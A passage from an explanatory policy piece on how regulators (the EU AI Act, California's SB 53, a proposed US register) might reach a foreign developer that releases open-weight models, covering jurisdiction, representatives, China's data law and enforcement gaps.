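| California's SB 53 | Only if the model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Penalties, if an American court accepted that it had jurisdiction |
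| Thomas's proposal | Its model would need clearance, but the developer could not become a voting member | A ban on American companies deploying the model until it passed |

Under the AI Act, most foreign providers have to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps their documents and answers the Commission's questions. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. If our developer's model took less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact. Above that level, the developer has to appoint a representative. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it, but the developer has no European bank account to collect the fine from.

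A developer can also try to avoid EU regulation by forbidding Europeans to use its model, as Meta did with Llama 4. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company, instead of the developer, as the model's provider. The Commission can then require the company to answer questions, although the company will not have the original training records.

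California would have trouble starting a case against a foreign developer that makes its model files available to the whole world. American courts generally require a deliberate connection between a foreign company and the state, and worldwide availability is a weak one. Selling API access to Californian businesses would be much stronger evidence of a connection. The revenue threshold may also exempt the developer, since a company that gives its models away can have a very capable model and modest sales.

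Chinese law might also stop the developer from cooperating. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement without official approval. FINRA acknowledges in its notice that it faces similar conflicts, but it makes no exception for them. It can be strict because its members need permission to trade in the United States. The developer in Hangzhou needs no permission to post a file, so it might not reply to an equally strict regulator.

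Regulators can still pressure the companies that distribute or use the model. Thomas proposes that the government keep a register of open-weight models that have passed publicly funded safety tests. American businesses could deploy only models on the register, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the models' safeguards.

Such a register would give the developer a reason to care about an evaluator's verdict if the developer wanted American businesses to use its models. It would not give the evaluator access to the developer's training records or internal test results. Thomas accepts that it would also do little to stop individuals from using the models, since they could download the weights from a foreign site and run them at home.
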